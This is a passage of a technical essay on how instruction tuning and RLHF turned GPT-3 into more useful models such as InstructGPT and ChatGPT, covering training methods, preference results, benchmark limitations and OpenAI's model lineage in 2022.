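| June 2022 | GitHub Copilot, general release | 1.2 million developers in the preview year | $10 a month | GitHub |
| 2022 | OpenAI as a whole | – | Just under $30 million, projected | Kahn |

A dash marks a missing figure, which the company may well have published. The gaps matter most for the copywriting tools, whose customers were paying for ordinary writing, and for Copilot's subscribers. The rows also count different things, so together they do not show a single trend. The users counted include both players who tried a free game once in a month and programmers who relied on Copilot every day.

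The table can still support Christiano's picture of gradual progress. Many people were using language models nearly three years before ChatGPT, first for amusement and then for work. Developers worked around the base model's tendencies with hidden prompts, fine-tuning, and products whose users wanted the model to continue their text. These solutions were partial, but they could be sold. Codex's scores also rose smoothly as the models became larger, and Tabnine had already sold code completion with a much weaker model. On this view, ChatGPT continued a trend that most people had not been following.

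But Yudkowsky's side can point out that the successful products were narrow. AI Dungeon worked because mistakes hardly mattered. Copywriting tools worked because an expert had written the prompts and customers could discard bad drafts, and Copilot worked because its users wanted their code continued. Few people could expect the model to help with a problem of their own. Marketers were using AI Dungeon to write advertisements, which suggests that many more people wanted that kind of help.

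Programming allows a rough comparison of the two views. Copilot needed little instruction tuning and was saving people time by mid-2022, while there is much less evidence of practical value in tasks where users had to make a request. This is what one would expect if the models' tendency to continue text made them less useful for those tasks. But code differs from other writing in other respects too. OpenAI had trained Codex on a great deal of additional code, programmers can run a program to see if it works, and they adopt new software more readily than most people do. The comparison therefore supports the idea that something was missing, but it does not show that it was instruction tuning.

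Revenue is a poor test of Christiano's forecast for Codex. Copilot would need about 83,000 subscribers at $10 a month, or 7% of the people who had tried the preview, to pass his starting ceiling of $10 million a year. But that price is weak evidence of Copilot's value to a professional who saves several hours a month, and students could use it free.

OpenAI's total is harder to reconcile with the view that instruction tuning alone released a large amount of value. InstructGPT was the default model for API customers for nearly all of the year in which the company expected to earn less than $30 million. Businesses may have needed longer to build on it, or the value may have gone to their customers. A model that followed instructions may also have been of limited use to the public while people could reach it only through a service for developers or somebody else's product.

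## How models were trained to follow instructions, 2021 to early 2022

Products such as Jasper used hidden prompts to work around GPT-3's tendency to continue text. Further training could change that tendency, and by 2021 several research groups were trying this. Two of them rewrote old academic test questions as instructions. OpenAI instead paid people to answer the kinds of requests its customers typed and to rank its models' answers, which led to InstructGPT.

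### Old test questions rewritten as instructions

Researchers have long built datasets for particular language tasks, such as translating sentences or judging whether a film review is favourable. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) took 62 of these datasets and wrote ten templates for each, most of which put the task in plain English. For example, an English sentence paired with its French version became a request to translate the sentence, followed by the answer. Some templates reversed the task and asked the model to write a film review. The Google team tuned a base model with 137 billion parameters, or weights, on all of this data and called the result FLAN. The tuning took less than 2% as many steps as pretraining.

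To find out whether FLAN had improved at more than the tasks it was trained on, the team sorted the datasets into 12 types of task and tested the model only on types left out of its training. For natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, they tuned a separate copy of the model without any inference datasets. They also left out paraphrasing datasets because that task was too similar.

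FLAN scored higher than GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model saw worked examples, and on 10 when only GPT-3 saw them. But the two models had different pretraining, so comparing FLAN with its own base model is fairer. Tuning raised scores on most datasets but did little for seven tasks that tested common sense or the meaning of pronouns; FLAN beat its base model on only three of them. Many of the seven were written as unfinished passages for the model to complete. The base model had already been trained to continue text, so it didn't need tuning to handle tasks in that form.

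Wei and colleagues also tested whether the instructions mattered or whether practice on the tasks was enough. They tuned the model on the same datasets without instructions, so that a translation exercise was just an English sentence followed by a French one. This model did substantially worse on unfamiliar tasks. Training on task descriptions was necessary for the model to make good use of new ones later.

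Webson, Raffel and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, did much the same thing at about the same time with T0, a model with 11 billion parameters. They collected templates through an open call, which 36 contributors in eight countries answered. The organisers encouraged variety. For example, one template for spotting duplicate questions on Quora has the user explain that they are an administrator and ask whether they can merge two posts. T0 matched or beat GPT-3, which is about 16 times larger, on 9 of 11 datasets from unfamiliar tasks.

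One of the two exceptions was HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible ending to a passage. T0's median score was 34% with instructions in the prompt and 58% when Webson and colleagues removed them. Instructions can lower even a tuned model's score when the task is already to continue a text.

They also tested how much GPT-3 depended on wording by asking it one set of yes-or-no inference questions in ten different ways. One wording gave 59% accuracy, while the other nine gave a median of 53%, about what guessing would achieve. Anyone who tried only one of those nine would have concluded that GPT-3 couldn't do the task. Estimates of a base model's latent capability therefore depend on how thoroughly the testers searched for prompts.

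### Whether tuning needs a large model

Wei and colleagues repeated the FLAN experiment on models of five sizes. Tuning greatly improved performance on unfamiliar tasks at 68 billion and 137 billion parameters, but worsened it at 8 billion and below.

Instruction tuning helped large models more and made small ones worse, which has two possible explanations. One is that the capability was latent. If tuning only brings out what pretraining has put into a model, it should have little to bring out of a small one. The other, suggested by Wei and colleagues, is that large models learn more from tuning. A small model may use up all its capacity on the 40 or so tasks it practises, while a large one has enough left over to learn how to follow instructions in general. Both explanations predict that large models gain more, so the larger gains aren't evidence for one over the other. But the second also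 explains why small models got worse, which latent capability does not do by itself.

With T0, however, Webson and colleagues found that tuning helped a model with only 3 billion parameters. They suggested this might be because T0's base model, Google's T5, had spent most of its pretraining filling in gaps in text instead of predicting the next token, or because their templates were more varied than FLAN's. Google later applied an expanded version of the FLAN method to T5, using 1,836 tasks and models from 80 million to 11 billion parameters, according to the catalogue *Transformer models* (2023), so its researchers evidently did not treat 8 billion as a minimum. The threshold is probably specific to FLAN's recipe and base models.

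The disagreement matters for the missing-piece argument. Christiano expected developers to find a very helpful ingredient early because they would be looking for it. But a laboratory that tried FLAN's recipe in 2019 on GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters, might have seen scores fall and given up on the idea. An easy fix could go unnoticed in this way until the rest of the system was good enough. With T0's recipe, the same laboratory might well have seen an early gain.

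### Demonstrations from 40 contractors

OpenAI wanted to train on its customers' requests, but customers seldom typed plain instructions into GPT-3, presumably because it handled them badly. Ouyang and colleagues therefore began by asking contractors to write arbitrary tasks, instructions with several worked examples, and requests based on the plans companies had described when applying for access to the API. OpenAI trained a first instruction-following model on this material and released it to customers as a beta in early 2021. People then began typing instructions into the Playground, OpenAI's web page for trying out its models, and those requests made up most of the later data.

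About 40 contractors, hired through Upwork and the data company Scale AI, wrote the answers and ranked the models' outputs. OpenAI chose them partly for how well they recognised sensitive content and how often they agreed with its researchers. OpenAI used a separate set of prompts for each of the three stages of training.

| Stage of training | Prompts | From contractors | From customers | What the contractors added |
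|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | A written answer |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of four to nine answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

The first row overstates the number of distinct requests, because the team made several training examples from a single instruction by changing the worked examples that came with it. The answers were also short. Based on the average lengths Ouyang and colleagues report, all the written answers, including some they kept back for checking, totaled about 620,000 tokens, roughly two millionths the size of GPT-3's pretraining data.

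These requests were quite different from academic test questions. In the set used for the reward model, about 46% asked the model to write text, such as an advertisement or a story, and 11% asked for ideas. Only 8% were conversation, since dialogue did not become central until ChatGPT.

In the SFT stage, the team trained GPT-3 on the demonstrations 16 times. After one pass, the model began getting worse at predicting answers it had not seen, which is normally a sign to stop. But people preferred its outputs after further training, so the team continued. How well the model predicted contractors' exact words was a poor guide to how much they liked its answers.

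### Turning rankings into a reward

To train the reward model, the team showed a contractor between four and nine answers to the same prompt and asked for a ranking. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs, and one of nine contains 36. For each pair, the reward model should give the preferred answer the higher score. Training adjusts its weights to make the following quantity as small as possible:

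loss = −(1 / number of pairs) × E[ log σ( r(x, w) − r(x, l) ) ]

Here x is the prompt, w is the answer the contractor preferred, l is the other answer and r is the reward model's score. E is the average over the ranked data. The function σ turns the difference between the two scores into the reward model's estimate of the probability that a person would prefer w. Dividing by the number of pairs stops a prompt with nine answers from counting six times as much as one with four.

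If the reward model scores one answer at 2 and another at 1, the difference of 1 gives a 73% probability that a person prefers the first. The pair adds 0.31 to the loss if the contractor preferred the first answer, and 1.31 if the contractor preferred the second. The more confident a wrong prediction is, the more it adds to the loss. Only differences between scores affect the loss, so the team shifted the scores to make the contractors' own written answers average zero.

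The reward model had 6 billion parameters, even when it was used to train the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. It predicted the preferred answer about 70% of the time when tested on contractors whose rankings were not in its training data. The contractors agreed with one another only 73% of the time, so there was little room for improvement.

### Training against the reward model

For the last stage, the team used an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) to train the SFT model against these scores. The model wrote 256,000 answers to customers' prompts, which means that each prompt came up about eight times. Training aimed to make the following quantity as large as possible:

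objective = E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) ] + γ E[ log π(z) ]

The first term, r(x, y), is the reward model's score for the model's answer y to the prompt x. If training used only this term, the model could drift towards strange text that happened to score well, because the reward model imitates the contractors' judgments imperfectly.

The second term limits that drift. π(y | x) is the probability the model in training gives its answer, and π₀(y | x) is the probability the original SFT model gives the same answer. The further π(y | x) rises above π₀(y | x), the more the formula subtracts. Researchers call this a KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The team set β, the strength of the penalty, to 0.02, so a 100-token answer loses one point of reward if each token is about 1.65 times as likely as it was in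 the SFT model. Contractors gave poor ratings to models trained with no penalty and to models trained with a penalty 100 times as strong.

In the last term, z is a passage from GPT-3's original pretraining data, not a request, and the model is rewarded for still predicting such passages well. The team added this term because reinforcement learning had lowered the model's scores on some public datasets, and strengthening the KL penalty did not restore them. The term's weight, γ, was 27.8. InstructGPT normally refers to the version trained with all three terms.

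### What the contractors preferred

The main test used prompts from customers whose requests had not appeared in the training data. Contractors compared answers from different models, and the table gives the results for versions with 175 billion parameters. The last column converts each percentage into Elo points, the scale used for chess ratings, with the formula 400 × log₁₀(p / (1 − p)), where p is the share of comparisons won. A lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds of winning a comparison.

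| InstructGPT compared with | InstructGPT preferred | Lead in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-3 | 85 ± 3% | 301 |
| GPT-3 tuned on T0's data | 79 ± 4% | 230 |
| GPT-3 tuned on FLAN's data | 78 ± 4% | 220 |
| GPT-3 after SFT only | 73.4 ± 2% | 176 |
| GPT-3 with a few-shot prompt | 71 ± 4% | 156 |

The few-shot prompt reduces InstructGPT's lead from 301 points to 156. So if preferences all fit on one scale, a good prompt closes just under half the gap, though with the margins of error it could be anywhere from about a quarter to nearly two thirds.

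The results in the table do not quite fit on one scale. The SFT model beat the FLAN-tuned model in about 70% of comparisons, a lead of 149 points. Adding InstructGPT's 176-point lead over the SFT model gives 325 points, which implies that InstructGPT would beat the FLAN-tuned model in 87% of comparisons, but it won only 78%. The few-shot prompt also appears slightly stronger than SFT in the table, although Ouyang and colleagues rank SFT higher overall. "About half" is therefore a rough figure, but the results still suggest that prompts accounted for some of the improvement and not all of it.

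The size of the gap also depends on how hard the researchers looked for a good prompt. Two of them competed to find one. Each spent an hour with GPT-3 and submitted his two best prefixes, and the reward model chose the winner, which was then placed in front of every request. A copywriting company would have spent longer and written a separate prompt for each kind of task, so specialists could probably have closed more of the gap. The gap would have been wider for a casual user, who would not have spent an hour on a prompt.

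The test could have favoured InstructGPT, because customers had written the requests for an instruction-following model. The team therefore ran a second test on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, many of which contained examples or a half-finished document. The results changed little, so InstructGPT's advantage over plain GPT-3 extended to users who had learned how to prompt the older model.

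Contractors also found that InstructGPT made something up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3, on tasks that required the model to use only information from the prompt, such as summarising an article. InstructGPT was also better at obeying explicit limits, such as a maximum number of paragraphs.

The answers that contractors preferred were not always useful. The contractors had to guess what a customer had wanted, and usually only one of them judged each comparison. Other contractors, who had produced none of the training data, had similar preferences, so InstructGPT had probably not just learned the tastes of the people who trained it. But the rankings do seem to have encouraged some habits, such as hedging. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT offered several theories and added that no hard scientific evidence supported them. Ouyang and colleagues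 suspect that it hedged so much because they had told contractors to reward humility.

### Why the academic datasets did worse

The experiment also included models tuned on FLAN's and T0's data, starting from the same 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 as InstructGPT. Each was trained on roughly a million examples, compared with 13,000 for the SFT model. They did better than plain GPT-3 and about as well as GPT-3 with a good prompt, but worse than the SFT model.

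Ouyang and colleagues attribute this to the choice of tasks. Academics prefer tasks that a computer can mark, such as classification and questions with definite answers. But these made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. The academic datasets were also less varied than what customers asked for.

The results suggest that tuning taught the model not only to follow instructions instead of continuing text, but also what a good answer looks like for particular kinds of request. A model trained mostly to give one-word labels was therefore poorly prepared to write an advertisement. If tuning had taught only a general switch to following instructions, either kind of data should have worked.

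InstructGPT could often follow instructions in French and answer questions about programs, even though more than 96% of its tuning data was in English and very little involved code. Its knowledge of French must have come from pretraining. Tuning had taught it to treat a request as something to answer, and this generalized to other languages and to code, though imperfectly. It often answered in English when the instruction was in another language.

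### A small tuned model against a large untuned one

Contractors preferred the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to plain GPT-3, with 175 billion, and this result drew the most attention. Ouyang and colleagues claim that, on the kinds of task their customers brought, tuning did more to make models helpful to users than making them over 100 times larger. They do not claim that it did more to improve the models' abilities.

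*Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) tested GPT-3 and InstructGPT models on a task with a definite answer, removing offensive words from a sentence by following written feedback. The largest GPT-3 succeeded 38.5% of the time and the largest InstructGPT 35.6%, a difference small enough to be chance. At about 1.3 billion parameters, GPT-3 succeeded 1.1% of the time and InstructGPT 2.5%. Success on this task depended heavily on size and hardly at all on instruction tuning, so the small InstructGPT that contractors preferred to the large GPT-3 would have done much worse than it here.

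Both findings can be true, because a small model that attempts an answer, even a mediocre one, will beat a large model that only continues the request. The preference test mostly measured how well each model responded to a plain request, while the word-removal task came closer to measuring what each model was capable of.

This also helps explain the size threshold in FLAN. Wei and colleagues tested models on types of task that were not used in tuning, and at 8 billion parameters tuning made performance worse. InstructGPT was tested on familiar kinds of request from new customers, and tuning helped even at 1.3 billion parameters. A small model can apparently learn to behave like an assistant on common requests without extending that behaviour very far to unfamiliar kinds of task.

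### The cost of tuning and the date of its release

Ouyang and colleagues give the amount of computation in petaflop/s-days. A petaflop/s-day is the number of operations a machine performs in a day at a million billion operations a second.

| Training run | Petaflop/s-days | Share of GPT-3's pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 pretraining | 3,640 | 100% |
| SFT, 175 billion parameters | 4.9 | 0.13% |
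| InstructGPT, 175 billion parameters | 60 | 1.6% |

The figures leave out the contractors' wages, the researchers' time and the failed runs, although Ouyang and colleagues say that the data and the experimental runs also cost only a fraction of what GPT-3 did. They reckoned that spending on tuning existing models was helping customers more than spending on larger ones. SFT alone used only 13,000 examples and less than a twelfth of the computing in the InstructGPT run, so other laboratories that already had a large base model could easily have afforded to try it.

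OpenAI had most of the method before GPT-3 reached customers. Its researchers had already used RLHF to train language models to summarise text. Less than a year after opening the API in June 2020, OpenAI offered customers a first instruction-tuned model, which had learned only from demonstrations. That fits the expectation of early, partial versions held by Christiano, who worked on InstructGPT while at OpenAI. OpenAI's earlier decision to sell GPT-3 without instruction tuning fits less well, because the computing would have added so little to the cost.

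OpenAI kept the instruction-tuned models in beta for more than a year before making them the default in January 2022. Fortune (2022) reported that customers who had tried InstructGPT much preferred its responses. Customers could still select plain GPT-3. Developers had nearly two years of access to a model that followed plain instructions before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

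## Why benchmark scores stayed flat while human preference rose

Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to plain GPT-3's 85% of the time, but the two models' scores on academic benchmarks were about the same on average, and InstructGPT did worse on several. OpenAI found a similar pattern with GPT-4, which did almost equally well on exams before and after RLHF. There is some evidence for two explanations. Tuning may help users in ways these tests don't measure, and people who compare answers may be partly judging style.

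### InstructGPT's results on public datasets

Ouyang and colleagues tested their models on public datasets, both with and without worked examples in the prompt. SQuADv2 and DROP contain questions about a passage, such as which age group in a city is the second largest. Their F1 score measures how much the words of the model's answer overlap with those of a reference answer. BLEU similarly compares a model's translation with a human one. RTE tests whether a model can tell if a passage supports a conclusion, and HellaSwag, which was also used to test T0, whether it can choose the right ending for a passage. The table gives scores out of 100 for the 175-billion-parameter models.

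| Dataset | Examples in the prompt | GPT-3 | RLHF without pretraining text | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (F1) | No | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| SQuADv2 (F1) | Yes | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (F1) | No | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| DROP (F1) | Yes | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English (BLEU) | No | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| French to English (BLEU) | Yes | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (accuracy) | No | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |
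| RTE (accuracy) | No | 56.3 | 70.4 | 66.8 |

When the team trained only on the reward model's scores and the KL penalty, the model lost about 21 points on SQuADv2 and 15 on translation (fourth column). Researchers use the term "alignment tax" for a decline in a model's other abilities caused by training it to behave as people want. A high alignment tax would give developers a reason to keep using untuned models.

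Adding pretraining text repaired much of the damage. Without examples in the prompt, InstructGPT still trailed GPT-3 by 4 points on SQuADv2, 12 on DROP and 5 on translation. With examples, the gap disappeared on SQuADv2 and shrank to 2 points on DROP and 3 on translation. A crude average over eight datasets went from 58.9 for GPT-3 to 57.7 for InstructGPT without examples, and from 63.1 to 64.8 with them. (This leaves out two summarisation datasets whose printed scores are identical, probably by mistake.)

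Format may explain part of the remaining loss. If the reference answer is "25 to 44" and a model writes "It was people aged 25 to 44", the answer is right but gets an F1 score of only 60, because only three of its seven words match. Worked examples show the model that it should answer with a bare phrase, which would explain why they help InstructGPT so much on DROP. But format can't easily explain the fourth column, where the model remains 18 points behind GPT-3 on SQuADv2 even with examples, so that training seems to have done some real harm.

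The test format also helped GPT-3. Even without worked examples, the DROP prompt labelled the passage and the question and ended with "Answer:", which made GPT-3 likely to answer. The researchers cut off the output at the first line break, so GPT-3's score did not drop if it then invented another question. The scores therefore did not reflect the fault that most troubled its users.

The contractors' ratings didn't measure every ability either. Adding the pretraining text raised the SQuADv2 score by 16 points but made little difference to how often contractors preferred the model's answers. They were judging replies to customers' requests, most of which asked for writing or ideas, so a model could become much worse at reading a passage closely without their noticing.

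### GPT-4 before and after RLHF

OpenAI later gave the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams to GPT-4's base model and to the version trained with RLHF. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF version 74.0%, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023).

Scores on individual exams changed much more than the average. The tuned model did better on 13 exams and worse on 15. Its score rose from 58.3% to 71.7% on a chemistry exam for American school pupils and fell from 90.0% to 76.7% on one in microeconomics. The chemistry exam had only 60 questions and the microeconomics exam only 30, so these changes amount to eight and four answers, which chance could easily produce. The average also gives a 25-question maths contest as much weight as a 1,080-question medical test, on which the score fell from 77.9% to 74.7%.

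OpenAI concluded that post-training does not substantially alter the base model's capability. In the May 2023 lecture slides *Chain of thought prompting, Instruction tuning*, Schmidt wrote that the consensus at the time was that almost all capabilities come from the base model, and quoted the GPT-4 figures.

OpenAI's sample exam prompt is laid out as an answer key, with five solved problems, each followed by an explanation and a letter. The model then wrote an explanation for a sixth problem and chose a letter. A base model is good at continuing an answer key, so this was a fair test of its latent capability, but it didn't show how the model would respond if a student simply typed in the question.

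OpenAI did not make the same comparison for free-response questions, such as essays. It posed those questions as plain requests, which would probably have favoured the tuned model because it could follow instructions. Leaving them out was sensible, but the flat result therefore covers only multiple-choice questions with a prompt that supplied the answer format. A base model that knows enough law to pick the right option might still be unable to write a sound legal opinion from any simple prompt. The result also applies only to the post-training that GPT-4 had received by March 2023.

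RLHF did change GPT-4's calibration, which OpenAI also measured. A model is well calibrated if the answers it gives an 80% probability are right about 80% of the time. GPT-4's base model was highly calibrated on a sample of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and post-training made its calibration significantly worse. GPT-3.5 was poorly calibrated on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. When it gave an answer a probability of about 96%, it was right only 55% of the time, compared with 93% for GPT-4, according to *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023).

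A model's calibration can get worse while its exam score stays the same, because the score depends only on which answer the model gives the highest probability. Suppose a model gives its top answer a 40% probability on each of 100 questions and gets 40 right. If training raises those probabilities to 97% without changing the top answers, the model still gets 40 right but is now far too confident.

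### Scores based only on the answer letters

Many multiple-choice tests score a model without having it write anything. The tester puts the question and its options in a prompt, compares the probabilities the model assigns to A, B, C and D as the next token, and counts the most probable letter as the model's answer. OpenAI scored GPT-4 this way on translated versions of MMLU.

The table shows invented probabilities for one question whose correct answer is B.

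| Next token | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3% | 14.7% |
| B | 1.0% | 49.0% |
| C | 0.4% | 19.6% |
| D | 0.3% | 14.7% |
| Anything else | 98.0% | 2.0% |

Both models get full marks, since B is the most probable letter in both columns. But a user who samples text from the base model gets a letter only twice in 100 attempts, and the right one once. The rest of the time, the model might add a fifth option or start another question. With the tuned model, the user gets B 49 times in 100. Tuning made the right answer 49 times as likely to appear, but the benchmark score didn't change, because the probabilities of all four letters rose in the same proportion.

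*Look at the Text* (2024) explains that GPT-3 and similar base models followed instructions so poorly that testers could not interpret what they wrote. Ranking the answer options was therefore a better way to find out which answer a model favoured. But scores from this method don't depend on how well a model follows instructions, which is the main thing instruction tuning improves. We would therefore expect them to stay flat even if tuning had greatly improved the user's experience.

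Base models put some probability on tokens outside the given options. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) found in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* that listing the options in the prompt and adding as little as one worked example can shift more of this probability onto them, but doesn't reliably make the model more accurate.

Ranking can also underestimate a base model, particularly when the options are words instead of letters. Suppose a model gives "PC" a 3% probability, "computer" 2% and "phone" 2.5%. If the options are "computer" and "phone", and "computer" is correct, the scorer marks the model wrong, even though "PC" and "computer" together got 5%. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) adjusted for how likely each option was in that kind of task regardless of the question, and got better results from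 every GPT-2 and GPT-3 model they tried.

A tuned chat model may begin its reply with "Sure" or "The answer is", so the most probable letter from A to D at the first token can differ from the one it eventually writes. *My Answer is C* (2024) reports that first-token scores heavily misrepresented tuned models' written answers and depended more on the format of the prompt than those answers did. In *Look at the Text*, models generally scored higher on MMLU when the researchers read their written answers. First-token scoring can therefore hide a base model's failure to answer and lower a tuned model's score.

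### Tests that show the change

The difference is obvious when a model has to write its answer to a plain question. *A Systematic Study and Comprehensive Evaluation of ChatGPT on Benchmark Datasets* (Laskar, Bari and colleagues, 2023) tested a range of OpenAI models on 100 questions from each of two general-knowledge datasets, with and without an instruction to answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

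| Model | EfficientQA, with instruction | EfficientQA, without | WebQuestions, with instruction | WebQuestions, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (davinci) | 3 | 5 | 5 | 26 |
| Early instruction-tuned beta | 33 | 25 | 55 | 60 |
| Tuned GPT-3 (davinci-001) | 48 | 47 | 64 | 66 |
| ChatGPT | 78 | 75 | 80 | 78 |

Tuning raised GPT-3's score on EfficientQA from 3% to 48%. With only 100 questions, the 48% could be off by about 10 points either way, but the gain is far too large to be chance. Most of it probably came from answers the untuned model could already have given with a better prompt. ChatGPT's further gain is harder to interpret because ChatGPT also had a newer base model. On WebQuestions, adding an instruction cut GPT-3's score from 26% to 5%, which suggests that the base model treated the instruction as more text to continue.

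Instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit, also expose the difference. Tests like this can reveal faults that people overlook. When Laskar and colleagues asked ChatGPT for summaries within a length limit, it went over the limit 73.5% of the time on average. Ouyang and colleagues noticed that InstructGPT did worse when a request combined several conditions, such as a list of ten films made in the 1930s and set in France.

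Tuning does raise scores on some benchmarks. TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite a popular but false answer, such as whether you can teach an old dog new tricks. GPT-4's base model did only slightly better on it than GPT-3.5, but improved greatly after RLHF. Automatic scoring showed an even larger gain for InstructGPT, with the share of answers that were both true and informative rising from 25% to 69%. Two of the test's creators pointed out that the automatic scores exaggerated the gains, and Ouyang and colleagues thank them in the acknowledgements to the published version of their paper. Human raters found a small but significant improvement.

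A model can also score well for truthfulness on TruthfulQA by declining to answer. One version of the prompt included worked examples and an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless the model was certain. With this prompt, 85% of the answers from GPT-3 after SFT were true, but only 21% were both true and informative, so the high truthfulness score mostly reflected evasiveness rather than knowledge.

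### How much of the preference could be style

Human raters seem to value tuning more than large gains in exam performance. OpenAI found that raters preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5 on 70.2% of 5,214 user prompts, a lead of 149 Elo points. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU, compared with 70.0% for GPT-3.5, and placed in the top tenth of candidates on a simulated bar exam, while GPT-3.5 placed in the bottom tenth. InstructGPT's lead over plain GPT-3 was twice as large, at 301 points, although its average benchmark score hardly changed. The comparison is rough because the prompts and raters were different.

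This preference may be reasonable, since a user loses more from a model that doesn't answer than from one that answers a little less expertly. But raters may also be swayed by a confident tone, tidy formatting or length, since a longer answer looks more thorough and takes work to check. In their final evaluations, Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, which should have limited this bias, but contractors could only mark down the errors they noticed.

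Laskar and colleagues compared ChatGPT's summaries with those of the best specialised systems using ROUGE, which measures how much of a summary's wording matches a human-written one. ChatGPT scored much lower, with 36.0 against 47.2 on news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail* and 23.3 against 48.1 on a dataset called XSUM. Yet when the researchers themselves judged 50 summaries from each dataset, they preferred ChatGPT's 78% of the time on the first and 92% on the second. XSUM's reference summaries are very short, and ChatGPT's ROUGE score improved when the prompt set a word limit, so length evidently explains some of its low score. The judges either didn't mind the length or liked it, but the experiment doesn't show which, and ChatGPT's summaries may simply have been better.

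A cleaner experiment would have raters compare two answers with the same content, one of them longer or better presented. The next table shows what different results would imply for InstructGPT's 85% win rate over GPT-3, assuming that the effects of style and content add on the Elo scale. The win rates in the first column are hypothetical.

| Win rate of the better-styled answer when content is equal | Value of style in Elo points | Share of InstructGPT's 301-point lead | InstructGPT's win rate without the style advantage |
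|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0% | 85% |
| 60% | 70 | 23% | 79% |
| 70% | 147 | 49% | 71% |
| 80% | 241 | 80% | 59% |
| 85% | 301 | 100% | 50% |

Style could explain the whole lead only if raters chose the better-presented answer 85% of the time when the two answers were equally good in substance. That seems implausible, because the answers also differed in substance. GPT-3 often failed to attempt the task, and it made things up more often than InstructGPT did.

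Style is a more serious rival explanation when both models reliably answer the request. InstructGPT led the SFT version of GPT-3 by only 176 points, so a 60% preference for its style would account for 40% of that lead, compared with 23% of its lead over plain GPT-3. A model is also most likely to pick up raters' tastes during RLHF, because that stage relies on rankings. The case that tuning made GPT-3 more useful is therefore stronger for the first step, when the model went from continuing requests to answering them, than for the later step, when people came to like its answers more.

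## What changed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT in 2022

OpenAI built ChatGPT on GPT-3.5, a newer base model than GPT-3 that finished training in early 2022, although people often describe ChatGPT as GPT-3 with a chat window. By the time ChatGPT came out, the company had also changed the tuning method, the tuning data, the interface and the price. Developers could use some of these changes through the API months before the public saw any of them. Comparing those API models gives a rough idea of what each change contributed.

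### The models between GPT-3 and ChatGPT

*A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traces how OpenAI's models descend from one another, partly from an index OpenAI wrote for researchers. The table mostly follows that account and gives approximate dates for the two models numbered 002.

| Model | Available from | Built on | Training |
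|---|---|---|---|
| davinci | June 2020 | – | Base GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters |
| text-davinci-001 | By early 2022 | davinci | Supervised, on good answers by people and models |
| code-davinci-002 | Spring 2022 | Not disclosed | Base GPT-3.5, on text and code |
| text-davinci-002 | Spring 2022 | code-davinci-002 | Supervised, by the same method as text-davinci-001 |
| text-davinci-003 | Late November 2022 | A GPT-3.5 model | RLHF |
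| ChatGPT | End of November 2022 | A GPT-3.5 model | SFT and RLHF, on conversations and InstructGPT's data |

OpenAI used the name InstructGPT for text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, but it trained neither with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method the InstructGPT paper is known for. It trained them to imitate answers written by people and answers from its own models that contractors had rated seven out of seven. In this series, only text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT were trained with RLHF, and OpenAI released them within days of each other.

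The step from GPT-3 to code-davinci-002 is the least documented. OpenAI described the new model as a descendant of GPT-3 and said that its training data included billions of lines of public source code. AIwire (2022) adds that the text and code dated from before the last quarter of 2021. But OpenAI did not say whether it had continued training the old model or started again, or how large the new one was. Ye and colleagues therefore connect GPT-3 to GPT-3.5 with a dashed line in their family tree of the models.

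Fu, Peng and Khot (2022), in *How does GPT Obtain its Ability?*, argued that OpenAI had probably started from a different model than GPT-3. They finished their analysis on 11 December 2022, less than two weeks after ChatGPT's release. They reached this view partly because code-davinci-002 could take in about 8,000 tokens at a time, while GPT-3 could take in only 2,048. GPT-3 had learned a separate set of numbers for each position in its input, so it had none for the 5,000th token. This is decent evidence for a new model, but OpenAI could also have added the extra positions to GPT-3 through further training.

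Customers who switched from GPT-3 to text-davinci-002 in mid-2022 had little reason to suspect that its base model was new. According to AIwire, OpenAI had not announced GPT-3.5 before it released ChatGPT. Even text-davinci-003 was called GPT-3, as in the title of Karhade's *OpenAI Released GPT-3 Text-davinci-003. I Compared It With 002*. This is probably one reason people believed ChatGPT was GPT-3. Anyone who credited the 2022 improvement to instruction tuning was therefore comparing models that differed in much more than their tuning.

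It is less clear which GPT-3.5 model OpenAI turned into ChatGPT. Fu and colleagues trace it to code-davinci-002. Ye and colleagues describe gpt-3.5-turbo, the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI later sold to developers, as an optimised form of text-davinci-003. They suggest it may have been smaller, which would help explain why it did worse on a few tasks. It also cost a tenth as much to use, which could be a sign of a smaller model, but OpenAI could also have cut the price because its software had become more efficient or because it wanted more customers.

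### How much came from the new base model

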